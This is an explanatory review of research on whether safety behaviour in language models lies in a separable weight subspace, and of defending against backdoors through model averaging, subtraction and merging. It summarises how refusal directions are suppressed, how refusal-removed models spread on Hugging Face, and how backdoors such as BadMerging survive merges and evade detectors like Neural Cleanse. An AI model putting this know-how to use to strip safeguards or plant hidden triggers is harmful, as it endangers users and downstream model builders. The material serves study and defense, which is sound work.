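Researchers usually look for a safety subspace by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer of a safety vector or of the change made by alignment training. SVD splits the layer's matrix of changes into simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input and moves the output in one direction with a certain strength. The output directions are at right angles to one another, and the squared strengths add up to the squared length of the whole change. If the strengths are 3 and 1, for example, the first direction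 accounts for 9/10 of the squared length. The k strongest directions span the candidate subspace.

Projection splits any other weight change v into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. If the columns of a matrix U are the k directions, the inside part is UUᵀv, and the overlap is its share of the squared length:

overlap = ‖UUᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

In a two-dimensional example, the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and a task vector is (2, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part inside the subspace is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The two parts have squared lengths of 4 and 1, so the overlap is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If this task vector had taught the model mathematics, projecting it off the subspace would discard most of what the model learned. A task vector of (0.8, −0.6) would have no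 overlap and lose nothing.

Reversing a vector's sign changes neither its overlap with a subspace nor Safe LoRA's similarity score. A random vector in d dimensions overlaps a k-dimensional subspace by k/d on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.5 when k is 1 and d is 2, but only 0.002 when k is 8 and d is 4,096.

### Evidence that safety is localized

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat that matter only for safety. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that mattered only for refusals. They compared directions in a similar way. The safety-critical parts made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the directions, and disabling them severely weakened safety while only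 slightly reducing accuracy on general tests.

This is good evidence that some parts of these models matter much more for safety than for anything else. But the search was designed to find such parts, so the result doesn't show that they contain all of a model's safety. When Wei and colleagues froze these parts, harmful fine-tuning could still undo the model's refusals unless it changed the model only slightly. They suggest fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

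Kim and colleagues found similar limits when they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task. The average attack success rate afterward was 53.8% with no weights frozen, 34.0% with the most safety-relevant 10% frozen and 18.4% with half frozen. They attribute this to safety being spread across many individual weights but more compact in other coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) involves both weights, so freezing only one doesn't protect it. Rotating the axes so that one points along (0.6, 0.8) makes it possible to protect that direction by freezing a single coordinate.

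WSR-Tune rotates each layer's coordinates to match the directions most active when the model refuses harmful requests. Freezing 10% of the rotated coordinates gave an attack success rate of 14.7%, lower than freezing half of the original weights did. The rotation helped less in a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Compared with freezing important weights in the original coordinates, it lowered the attack success rate from 9.2% to 6.9%, but also lowered math accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%.

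The best-known evidence for low rank comes from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and took the difference in each model as a candidate refusal direction. Suppressing the direction stopped most refusals with little effect on other abilities, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga. The finding is also relevant to the weights, because each layer's weights determine how much the layer adds to the activations along that direction.

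Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, describes research that found families of directions that control refusals. It also describes evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model couldn't do. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

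### Adding refusals through small edits

If safety is localized, a small edit should be able to strengthen it. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) strengthened refusals by changing less than 5% of a model's weights in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They ranked components of the feed-forward layers by how much they affect whether the model continues a refusal. They then trained two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, allowing only the highest-ranked components to change, and added the difference between their weights to the original model.

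For crime-related requests, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. An edit to the same kind of weights without the restriction raised the rate to 86.0%, but the model also refused 15.4% of harmless prompts. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, although one of the edits lowered the instruction-following score by 8.5 points.

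The selected components were also similar across five kinds of harm. On average, 57% of the components selected for either of two kinds were selected for both, compared with about 11% if a fifth of the components were chosen at random for each kind. This points to a common refusal mechanism.

Another control experiment is evidence against refusals having a unique location. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the components they had ranked least relevant, Llama's refusal rate for requests about crime still rose from 42.2% to 65.0%. In Gemma-3-4B, the refusal rate reached 79.8% with this edit, compared with 90.8% when they edited the selected components. The ranking clearly found better places to edit, but training can add refusals elsewhere. The edits also worked less well for legal advice, where Llama's refusal rate reached only 42.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute such results to the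 models not clearly separating harmful requests from harmless ones before editing.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, edited a small set of "safety neurons", which behave differently on harmful and harmless prompts. The edit makes harmful requests in other languages produce activations closer to those produced by English requests, while limiting changes on harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe responses to 313 requests fell from 64 to 4 in Chinese and from 157 to 112 in Bengali. The model's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 47.2% to 44.9%.

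Liang and colleagues' results are better evidence that a low-rank edit is enough than that safety depends on a unique set of neurons. On Llama-3.2-1B, an edit of rank 4 gave an attack success rate of 15.4%, about the same as the 16.2% from an edit of rank 512. But when they replaced their neurons with a set chosen by another method, the rate was 14.9%, slightly lower than the 17.5% from their own set. The neurons also differed between languages. Those for languages with little training data overlapped less with the English ones, which may explain why the edit helped less in Bengali. In Hebrew, the edit increased Llama-3.2-3B's unsafe responses from 39 to 46.

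### Evidence that safety is entangled with general learning

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether safety has a separable subspace and found no evidence that it does. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. The main candidate subspace came from the difference between each pre-trained model and its published aligned version, much as in Safe LoRA. Another came from training pre-trained models only on safe responses, to exclude the other changes that alignment training makes.

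They first fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. For each resulting weight change, they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the math change, but it contained about the same share of both. That share grew with the number of directions, as it did for two controls, one using a random selection of the alignment directions and the other using directions from a random matrix.

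The strongest alignment directions affected behavior more than the controls did. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, after training on mathematics. Harm is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of responses to harmful requests, from 1 (safest) to 5, after training on harmful data. "Random" is the random selection of alignment directions.

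| Model | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, strongest quarter | Accuracy, random quarter | Harm, aligned | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, strongest quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
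| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The strongest directions carried more of the gain in math than the random ones did in four of the five models, and more of the harm in all five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any change in these directions has a large effect on the model, whether the training data is useful or harmful.

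The two effects weren't equally strong in every model. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest quarter produced 36% of the full increase in harm, while the random quarter produced 10%. For accuracy, the figures were about 40% and 30%. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics in that model, although the two scales are hard to compare.

In a test closer to a real repair, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. Harm and accuracy fell together, whereas removing a separable safety subspace would have reduced harm with little loss of accuracy. Removing the strongest alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate. In Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on the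 mixture gave an accuracy of 30% and a harm score of 3.08. Keeping half of the directions gave 25% or 26% accuracy and a harm score between 2.09 and 2.15, whether the directions came from alignment or from either control.

A safety subspace might still exist outside the directions that alignment changed most. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the different weight changes. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety, so a shared safety subspace should make their directions especially similar. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the closest pair in any layer. The closest pair was usually the mathematical and harmful changes.

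Some of that similarity may have nothing to do with safety. Ponkshe and colleagues produced both the mathematical and harmful changes from the same aligned model with the same training settings, while other developers had done the alignment. But this can't explain the results for the models trained only on safe responses, where the closest pair was the mathematical change and the safety training itself.

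In the last test, Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, then compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful collections weren't consistently more similar to each other than to the directions for math. This doesn't contradict the existence of a refusal direction, because the test compares large sets of directions and could miss a single direction along which the average activations differ.

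General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point across all the projections, and the models refused between 3% and 6% of harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern when they projected one layer at a time, and when they used preference training to make a model safe.

The study's training on safe responses didn't work very well. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the published aligned version, so the models trained this way had little safety to locate. The subspaces were also fairly large. The smallest contained 1% of the available directions, or about 40 in a layer with 4,096, so the tests provide little evidence about whether one or two particular directions are separable.

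### Measuring overlap in merged models

Ma and colleagues, who built SkillSafe-Bench, tested a much narrower subspace. They took a public model whose refusals had been removed, subtracted its weights from those of the aligned original, and kept the eight strongest directions in each layer. The two models differ mainly in their refusals, so this subspace should contain less learning unrelated to refusal than one based on all of alignment training.

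Ma and colleagues then measured how much of each donor's task vector lay inside this subspace. The overlap was 0.99 for refusal-removed donors in Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and about 0.001 for mathematics. The refusal overlap is high partly because those donors came from the same source as the models that defined the subspace. The mathematics result is more informative, and the overlap was again about 0.001 for each task vector when they trained Qwen on programming, medicine, finance and law. That is close to the 0.002 expected by chance for eight directions out of 4,096, so learning these skills changed the refusal directions no more than an arbitrary weight change would.

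Their repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part of a task vector before adding it to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ − UUᵀτ)

The table shows the attack success rate on plain requests after merging four donors into Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 0.6. Qwen's own rate was 20%.

| Donor | Overlap | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, same method as the model that defined the subspace | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
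| Refusals removed by a different developer | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0.03 | 28% | 29% |
| Made unsafe by fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

With the first donor, SubSafe-Merge restored Qwen's original level of safety and left its math accuracy at 80%. The method also returned Llama and Mistral to about their original levels of safety. Jailbreak templates still succeeded on 76% of requests to the repaired Qwen, the same rate as for the original model.

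This success is weaker evidence for separability than it looks. When the overlap is 0.99, the projection discards almost the entire task vector, so the merged model is nearly the original Qwen. Its math score stayed the same because the donor had no new mathematical skill to transfer. A stronger test would use a task vector that contains both a useful skill and a loss of refusals.

SubSafe-Merge failed with the last donor, whose developer had removed its refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. This donor answered 63% of harmful requests before merging. Its task vector overlapped the subspace no more than the mathematics vector did, so SubSafe-Merge removed almost nothing, and the attack success rate fell only from 47% to 45%.

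Ma and colleagues found the same problem when they measured six public models meant to have no refusals. Five of them answered between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but their overlaps ranged from 0.99 down to 0.001. The sixth had an overlap of 0.003 and answered only 21%, about the same as the original Qwen. A high overlap is therefore a good reason to suspect a donor, but a low one is very little evidence either way about its safety. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing the donor's responses directly is more sensitive, although that requires running the model on harmful requests.

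### How a removable refusal direction can coexist with entangled safety

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to understand it, recognize that it is harmful, and produce a refusal. The last step may depend on a narrow signal, while the earlier ones draw on general knowledge and reading ability. If so, suppressing that signal would stop refusals without harming other skills, even if most of what makes the model safe is entangled with those skills.

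A simplified example shows why the tests can then give different results. Suppose a model's refusal strength is h × g, where h is how strongly the model recognizes harm and g is how strongly it turns that recognition into a refusal. The model refuses when h × g is above 0.5. An aligned model has g = 1, and a harmful request gives h = 1, so the model refuses.

Lowering either number can remove the refusal. A subspace computed from a model with g = 0 contains only the weights behind g. If another developer's fine-tuning lowers h to 0.4 instead, that model also stops refusing, but its task vector doesn't overlap the subspace, so projecting the vector off the subspace leaves h at 0.4. This matches SubSafe-Merge's failure on the fine-tuned donor, although Ma and colleagues didn't examine how that donor's refusals had changed. If the weights behind h also help the model understand ordinary questions,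 filtering out the harmful change there could remove useful learning too, as in the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues.

Ponkshe and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They accept that particular directions can strongly control refusals in a given model, but they dispute the further assumption that these directions contain only safety and stay the same when the model is trained further.

The simplified model also suggests why adding a safety vector can work when filtering fails. If fine-tuning has lowered h to 0.4, raising g to 2 gives a refusal strength of 0.8, so the model refuses again even though the original damage remains. However, the repaired model may also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. If such a request gives h = 0.3, the aligned model answers it, but the repaired one has a refusal strength of 0.6 and refuses. Raising g to only 1.4 gives 0.56 for the harmful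 request and 0.42 for the harmless one, so the model handles both correctly. This kind of repair therefore doesn't need a separate safety subspace.

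## Weakening backdoors by averaging and subtraction

A backdoor may be easier than refusals to separate from a model's useful skills, because it changes the model's behavior only on inputs that contain its trigger. Defenders have tried averaging a backdoored model with others, which dilutes the backdoor, and subtracting an estimate of the weight change that created it.

### Why averaging can remove a backdoor

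Suppose someone averages n models that share a base model and a task, and one of them has a backdoor. As a simplification, let s be the weight change that gives every model its skill and b the extra change that creates the backdoor. The average is

θ_merged = θ_base + s + b/n

All the models contribute s, so averaging keeps it in full. Only one contributes b, so its coefficient falls to 1/n.

Whether the weakened backdoor still works depends on how strongly the model favors the correct answer. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive when its score is above zero. A clearly positive review scores 3, and the trigger lowers the score by 8 in the backdoored model.

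| Models averaged | Backdoor's coefficient | Score with the trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 8 = −5 | Negative |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Negative |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 | Positive |

For this review, the attack fails once three models are averaged. For a lukewarm review that scores 1, it would take nine. The attack success rate is measured over many inputs with different thresholds, so it can fall gradually as n grows.

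The other models need to have the skill too. If the base model gives the review a score of 0, averaging it with the backdoored model halves both parts of that model's score and gives −2.5, which is still negative.

If each of the n models has a different backdoor, the average contains n weak ones, and perhaps none is strong enough to work. If m of the models share a backdoor, its coefficient in the average is m/n, so averaging doesn't weaken a backdoor that all the models share.

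This example assumes that the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to b, which isn't exactly true even in a simple network. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyzed a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. If fine-tuning changes the layers' weights by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the network multiplies its input by

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

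Halving both changes halves the two middle terms but cuts the last one to a quarter. Li and colleagues ignore the last term because it was small in their simulations. With one weight of 1 in each layer and changes of 0.1, halving the changes lowers their total effect from 0.21 to 0.1025, or about half. With changes of 1, the effect falls from 3 to 1.25. Real networks have many more layers, with nonlinear steps between them, so the linear approximation becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

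### Averaging a suspect model with others

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging a suspect model with others from public hubs in *Here's a Free Lunch*. The method requires no retraining or knowledge of the trigger. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT-Base, a small language model, on four classification tasks and poisoned 20% of the training examples. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, synonym substitutions, and words statistically associated with the attacker's label.

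The table gives attack success rates on SST-2, a set of film reviews. The last column shows how often a clean model outputs the attacker's label, either because it makes ordinary mistakes or because the trigger changes the wording.

| Trigger | No defense | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Those five plus a clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
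| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Label-associated words | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging five backdoored models together weakened the backdoors more than averaging one of them with a clean model. The dilution argument predicts this, because each backdoor's coefficient was 1/5 instead of 1/2.

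Arora and colleagues used the six-model average for their main comparison with other defenses. The table gives results averaged over the five triggers. Z-Defense removes suspicious examples from the training data, and DAN filters out suspicious inputs when the model is in use.

| Task | No defense | Averaging | Z-Defense | DAN | Clean model | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
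| Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 18.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Offensive posts | 96.8% | 50.5% | 57.1% | 27.2% | 42.4% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 40.8% | 19.2% | 2.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Question answering | 98.9% | 26.5% | 35.5% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

Averaging barely changed clean accuracy and brought attack success fairly close to the clean model's rate. DAN did better on two tasks, but it required knowing in advance how many inputs were poisoned. Two other baselines did worse than averaging on every task.

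A defender using a public hub rarely finds models trained on exactly the same data. Arora and colleagues therefore averaged the backdoored film-review models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. With the rare-word trigger, the attack succeeded 78% to 99.5% of the time after averaging with one clean model, 22% to 54% with two and 13.1% with three. The average of all four models had a clean accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 92.5% for the backdoored model alone.

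Attack success depended on which models were averaged with the backdoored one, as well as how many. For the inserted-sentence trigger, averaging with a model trained on Amazon reviews cut attack success to 23.9%, but averaging with one trained on IMDB reviews left it at 99.4%. The backdoor's coefficient was 1/2 in both cases, so 1/n alone can't predict attack success.

They also averaged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight sentiment models from Hugging Face whose training data they didn't know. This lowered attack success substantially.

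Longer training can make a backdoor harder to dilute. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine epochs (passes through the data) and its clean partner for three, attack success after averaging was 67.3%, well above the rates for the other combinations of training lengths. This fits the dilution argument if longer training produced a larger b. Differences in training length mattered much less when six models were averaged.

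The method also worked on a text generator that produced a malicious string in 98.5% of its responses to triggered prompts. Averaging this model with one clean model cut the rate to 2.0%. The merged model scored 55.5% on one language test, compared with 50.0% for the backdoored model and 61.8% for the clean one.

### When the models share a backdoor

Arora and colleagues assumed that any other backdoors in the merge would be different. Li and colleagues tested merges in which some backdoors were the same, using film-review classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT.

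| Models averaged | Coefficient of each trigger listed | Attack success, rare words | Attack success, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with each trigger | 1/2 | 56.3% | 7.4% |
| One with each trigger, plus one with a synonym trigger | 1/3 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Two with each trigger | 1/2 | 56.3% | 7.4% |

Averaging four models gave no more protection than averaging two, as expected from the coefficients. The results match to a tenth of a point, which suggests that each pair may have been identical copies. Separately trained models with the same trigger might not match so exactly.

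Another case fits the linear picture less well. Li and colleagues averaged two models with the same rare-word trigger but opposite target labels. The attack succeeded 78.0% of the time for one label and 2.4% for the other, although equal and opposite effects should have cancelled. One backdoor may have been much stronger, or the effects may not have added linearly.

Li and colleagues propose switching modules instead of averaging them. They take each part of a layer whole from one of the models and avoid placing connected parts from the same model together, aiming to break the path from the trigger to the attacker's label. In the four-model test, switching lowered the average attack success rate from 31.9% to 20.5%. With two models, switching also did better than averaging in most cases. It did worse when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data with the rare-word and inserted-sentence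 triggers, where the attack success rate was 50.9%, compared with 42.8% for averaging.

### Making a clean partner

A defender who can't find several models for the same task may be able to train one. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a clean copy of the pre-trained model on less than 10% of the training data, then merges it with the backdoored model using SLERP. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

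On film reviews, the two steps together cut the attack's success rate on a backdoored Llama-2 from 100% to 6.6%, while accuracy on clean inputs rose from 91.4% to 93.9%. Fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data left the attack's success rate at 100%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from merging alone.

An earlier method, *Fine-mixing* (2022), merges the backdoored model with the original pre-trained model. It resets some of the backdoored model's weights to their pre-trained values, then fine-tunes the result on a little clean data. Resetting more weights removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which the fine-tuning helps recover.

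### Subtracting the backdoor

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as the difference between two models fine-tuned on the same task, one with a backdoor and one without:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Unlike an ordinary task vector, this vector leaves out most of what the two models learned in common. Adding more of it to a clean image classifier sharply raised attack success, while accuracy stayed stable.

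As with RESTA's safety vector, the repair is perfect by definition on the model the vector came from. Its practical value depends on whether a defender without the clean model can estimate a useful vector.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, estimate the vector by making the backdoor stronger. They take examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, fine-tune the suspect model on them, and measure how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change:

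θ_repaired = θ_suspect − α(θ_strengthened − θ_suspect)

They choose α using a validation set. To work cleanly, the method requires weight disentanglement, meaning that the backdoor part of the weights affects only triggered inputs and the rest determines the output on clean ones. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by checking whether each part gave the same predictions on its own inputs when the other part was also present. The property held approximately over a wide range of coefficients.

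They repaired versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 2,000 triggered examples. Across three image datasets and three kinds of trigger, attack success rates fell from 91–100% to at most 2%. The repaired models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy, but the loss was larger relative to the gain from fine-tuning. In one case, fine-tuning on ImageNet had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and the repair lowered it to 63.9%, erasing more than two-fifths of the gain.

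A vector estimated from one model can also repair another model backdoored with the same trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues applied a vector from an ImageNet model to a model trained on scene photographs, in which the same patch trigger led to a different label. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. For a trigger blended across the whole image, accuracy fell to 62.9%, close to the 61.5% the model had before fine-tuning.

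### Subtraction when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has no triggered examples can try to reconstruct the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this with DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model represent many different images in nearly the same way. They added the pattern to clean images, identified the resulting label, and used these examples to estimate the vector.

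Abdelraheem and colleagues estimated a vector from a trigger recovered by DECREE, then subtracted it from the backdoored model. For three triggers in the smaller of two CLIP models, this cut attack success from 84–100% to below 1%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. In the larger model, where they required the repair to keep 98% of clean accuracy, a patch trigger still worked 15.3% of the time. DECREE can't detect an attack called BadCLIP, so the method has no trigger to estimate a vector from. When they used the real BadCLIP trigger instead, subtraction cut attack success in the larger model from almost 100% to 0.1%.

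Pawlak and colleagues skip the search. They create their own backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, compute its vector, and subtract that vector from a merged model that may contain a different backdoor. They tested this on averages of one backdoored CLIP image classifier and nine clean ones. Averaging alone reduced an ordinary backdoor's attack success to about 0.2% on CIFAR100, a set of small images, so they focused on BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging.

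BadMerging succeeded 27.3% of the time on CIFAR100 and 84.0% on 100 classes from ImageNet. Subtracting the white-square vector with a coefficient of 0.3 lowered these rates to 20.7% and 66.8% and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. A coefficient of 0.5 lowered the rates to 11.1% and 50.7% and reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points. The subtraction hardly affected a stronger attack built from several backdoor vectors, which still succeeded 94.7% and 99.8% of the time at a coefficient of 0.3.

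Some transfer is plausible because vectors from different attacks point in similar directions. The cosine similarity between vectors from BadMerging and from a simpler attack was 0.50 to 0.67. But part of that similarity could be an artifact if the vectors were all computed by subtracting the same clean model. Pawlak and colleagues describe their defense as a simple baseline rather than a complete solution, and they tested it only on image models.

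### What the defender needs

| Method | Other models | Data | Knowledge of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Several compatible models for the same task, without a shared backdoor | None | None |
| Lethe | The clean pre-trained model | A small part of the clean training data | None |
| Subtraction with a known trigger | None | Triggered examples and a validation set | The trigger and its label |
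| Subtraction with a reconstructed trigger | None | Clean images | None, but the search must find a working trigger |
| White-square subtraction | A clean and a backdoored model made by the defender | Any suitable training set | None |

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to check. Models from different accounts on a hub may have been trained on the same poisoned dataset or derived from the same backdoored model. A backdoor in the shared base model is worse, because the merging formula keeps the base weights at full strength. Arora and colleagues neutralized a backdoor planted in pre-trained weights, but they did so by averaging the affected models with others built on the original, clean weights.

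Someone who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure attack success after the repair. Clean accuracy is little help, because averaging barely changed it in Arora and colleagues' experiments. A defender who relies on averaging therefore has to judge the repair mainly by how many models were merged and where they came from.

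## Backdoors inherited through community merges

People who merge public models usually know little about how those models were trained. Pawlak and colleagues point out that merging usually assumes that the donors, the models that contribute weight changes to a merge, come from trustworthy sources. Averaging dilutes many backdoors, but some survive even when the attacker supplies only one donor and has no control over the merge.

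### Who uploads, merges and repackages models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer usually publishes them on a platform such as Hugging Face, where other people fine-tune the model and upload their own versions. Someone else may merge several of those versions, and another person may compress the result to run on an ordinary computer. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the popular model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has more than 160 merged derivatives.

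These chains often cross national borders. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a single contributor can introduce harmful behavior into one, and that responsibility is hard to establish. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measures one part of this supply chain, the refusal-removed models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The survey counts 12,360 repositories:

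| Kind of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 | 1.4% |

There were about 2.4 compressed copies for each original. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and only 24% of them also published compressed copies. Copying was far more concentrated than publishing originals, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies.

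Deleting an original doesn't remove the model from circulation. Other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, and some copies are on Ollama, a separate registry that Hugging Face doesn't control. One of the three largest copying accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the survey, but 10a Labs reports that its 936 models persist as copies elsewhere. Merging has a similar effect, because a merged model still contains what came from a donor model even if the donor's page disappears.

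These figures count models whose makers deliberately removed refusals, so they don't measure how common hidden backdoors are. 10a Labs found the models largely by searching for keywords that advertise the change, and a backdoored model with an ordinary name and description wouldn't appear in such a search. The counts are also approximate, because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked a sample by hand. In the experiments on backdoored merges described below, researchers backdoored the models themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it.

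Before merging, a user can check a donor model's architecture, stated base model, accuracy and answers to harmful requests, as well as how far its weights have moved from the base. But the training data is often unavailable, and trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered two-word triggers.

### BadMerging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that one contributor's backdoor can reliably survive merging, using image classifiers built on CLIP. The attacker trains and publishes one donor model, and has the public base model and data for that donor's task, but doesn't know which other models will be merged, which method will combine them or what the coefficients will be.

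The backdoor can target the attacker's own task or another contributor's. For example, a donor model trained to recognize everyday objects could make the merged model read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign whenever the trigger is present. To target another contributor's task, the attacker also needs the name of the chosen class and a few pictures of it (the experiments used five).

Zhang and colleagues merged six models for different tasks using five methods. Three of the methods, RegMean, AdaMerging and Surgery, use example inputs to adjust the merge. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker's donor was trained on CIFAR100. The earlier backdoor was the most successful of the four they compared, and it worked 100% of the time before merging.

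| Merging method | Earlier backdoor, own task | BadMerging, own task | BadMerging, another contributor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 20.9% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| TIES | 12.9% | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| RegMean | 5.4% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| AdaMerging | 28.3% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Surgery | 16.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |

Average accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a merge made from clean models, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the backdoor. In a larger version of CLIP, the attack on another contributor's task succeeded somewhat less often, 79% to 88% of the time.

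Adding donors weakened the backdoor only a little. Its success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 100% with two donors to 92.5% with eight. But these merges used task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient of 0.3, so adding donors did not shrink the backdoor's coefficient as it would in a plain average.

Dilution through plain averaging can weaken even BadMerging, but not reliably. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues averaged models trained for the same task, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In Pawlak and colleagues' ten-model averages, it was much weaker on CIFAR100 than on ImageNet classes.

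Zhang and colleagues tried four existing defenses:

- *Neural Cleanse* tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags a model whose anomaly score is above 2. The backdoored merged models scored between 0.89 and 1.78. One clean merged model scored 1.48, higher than its backdoored counterpart at 0.94.
- *MM-BD* looks for a class that the model favors abnormally strongly, and flags a model when its p-value is below 0.05. The backdoored merged models had p-values of 0.34 to 0.71.
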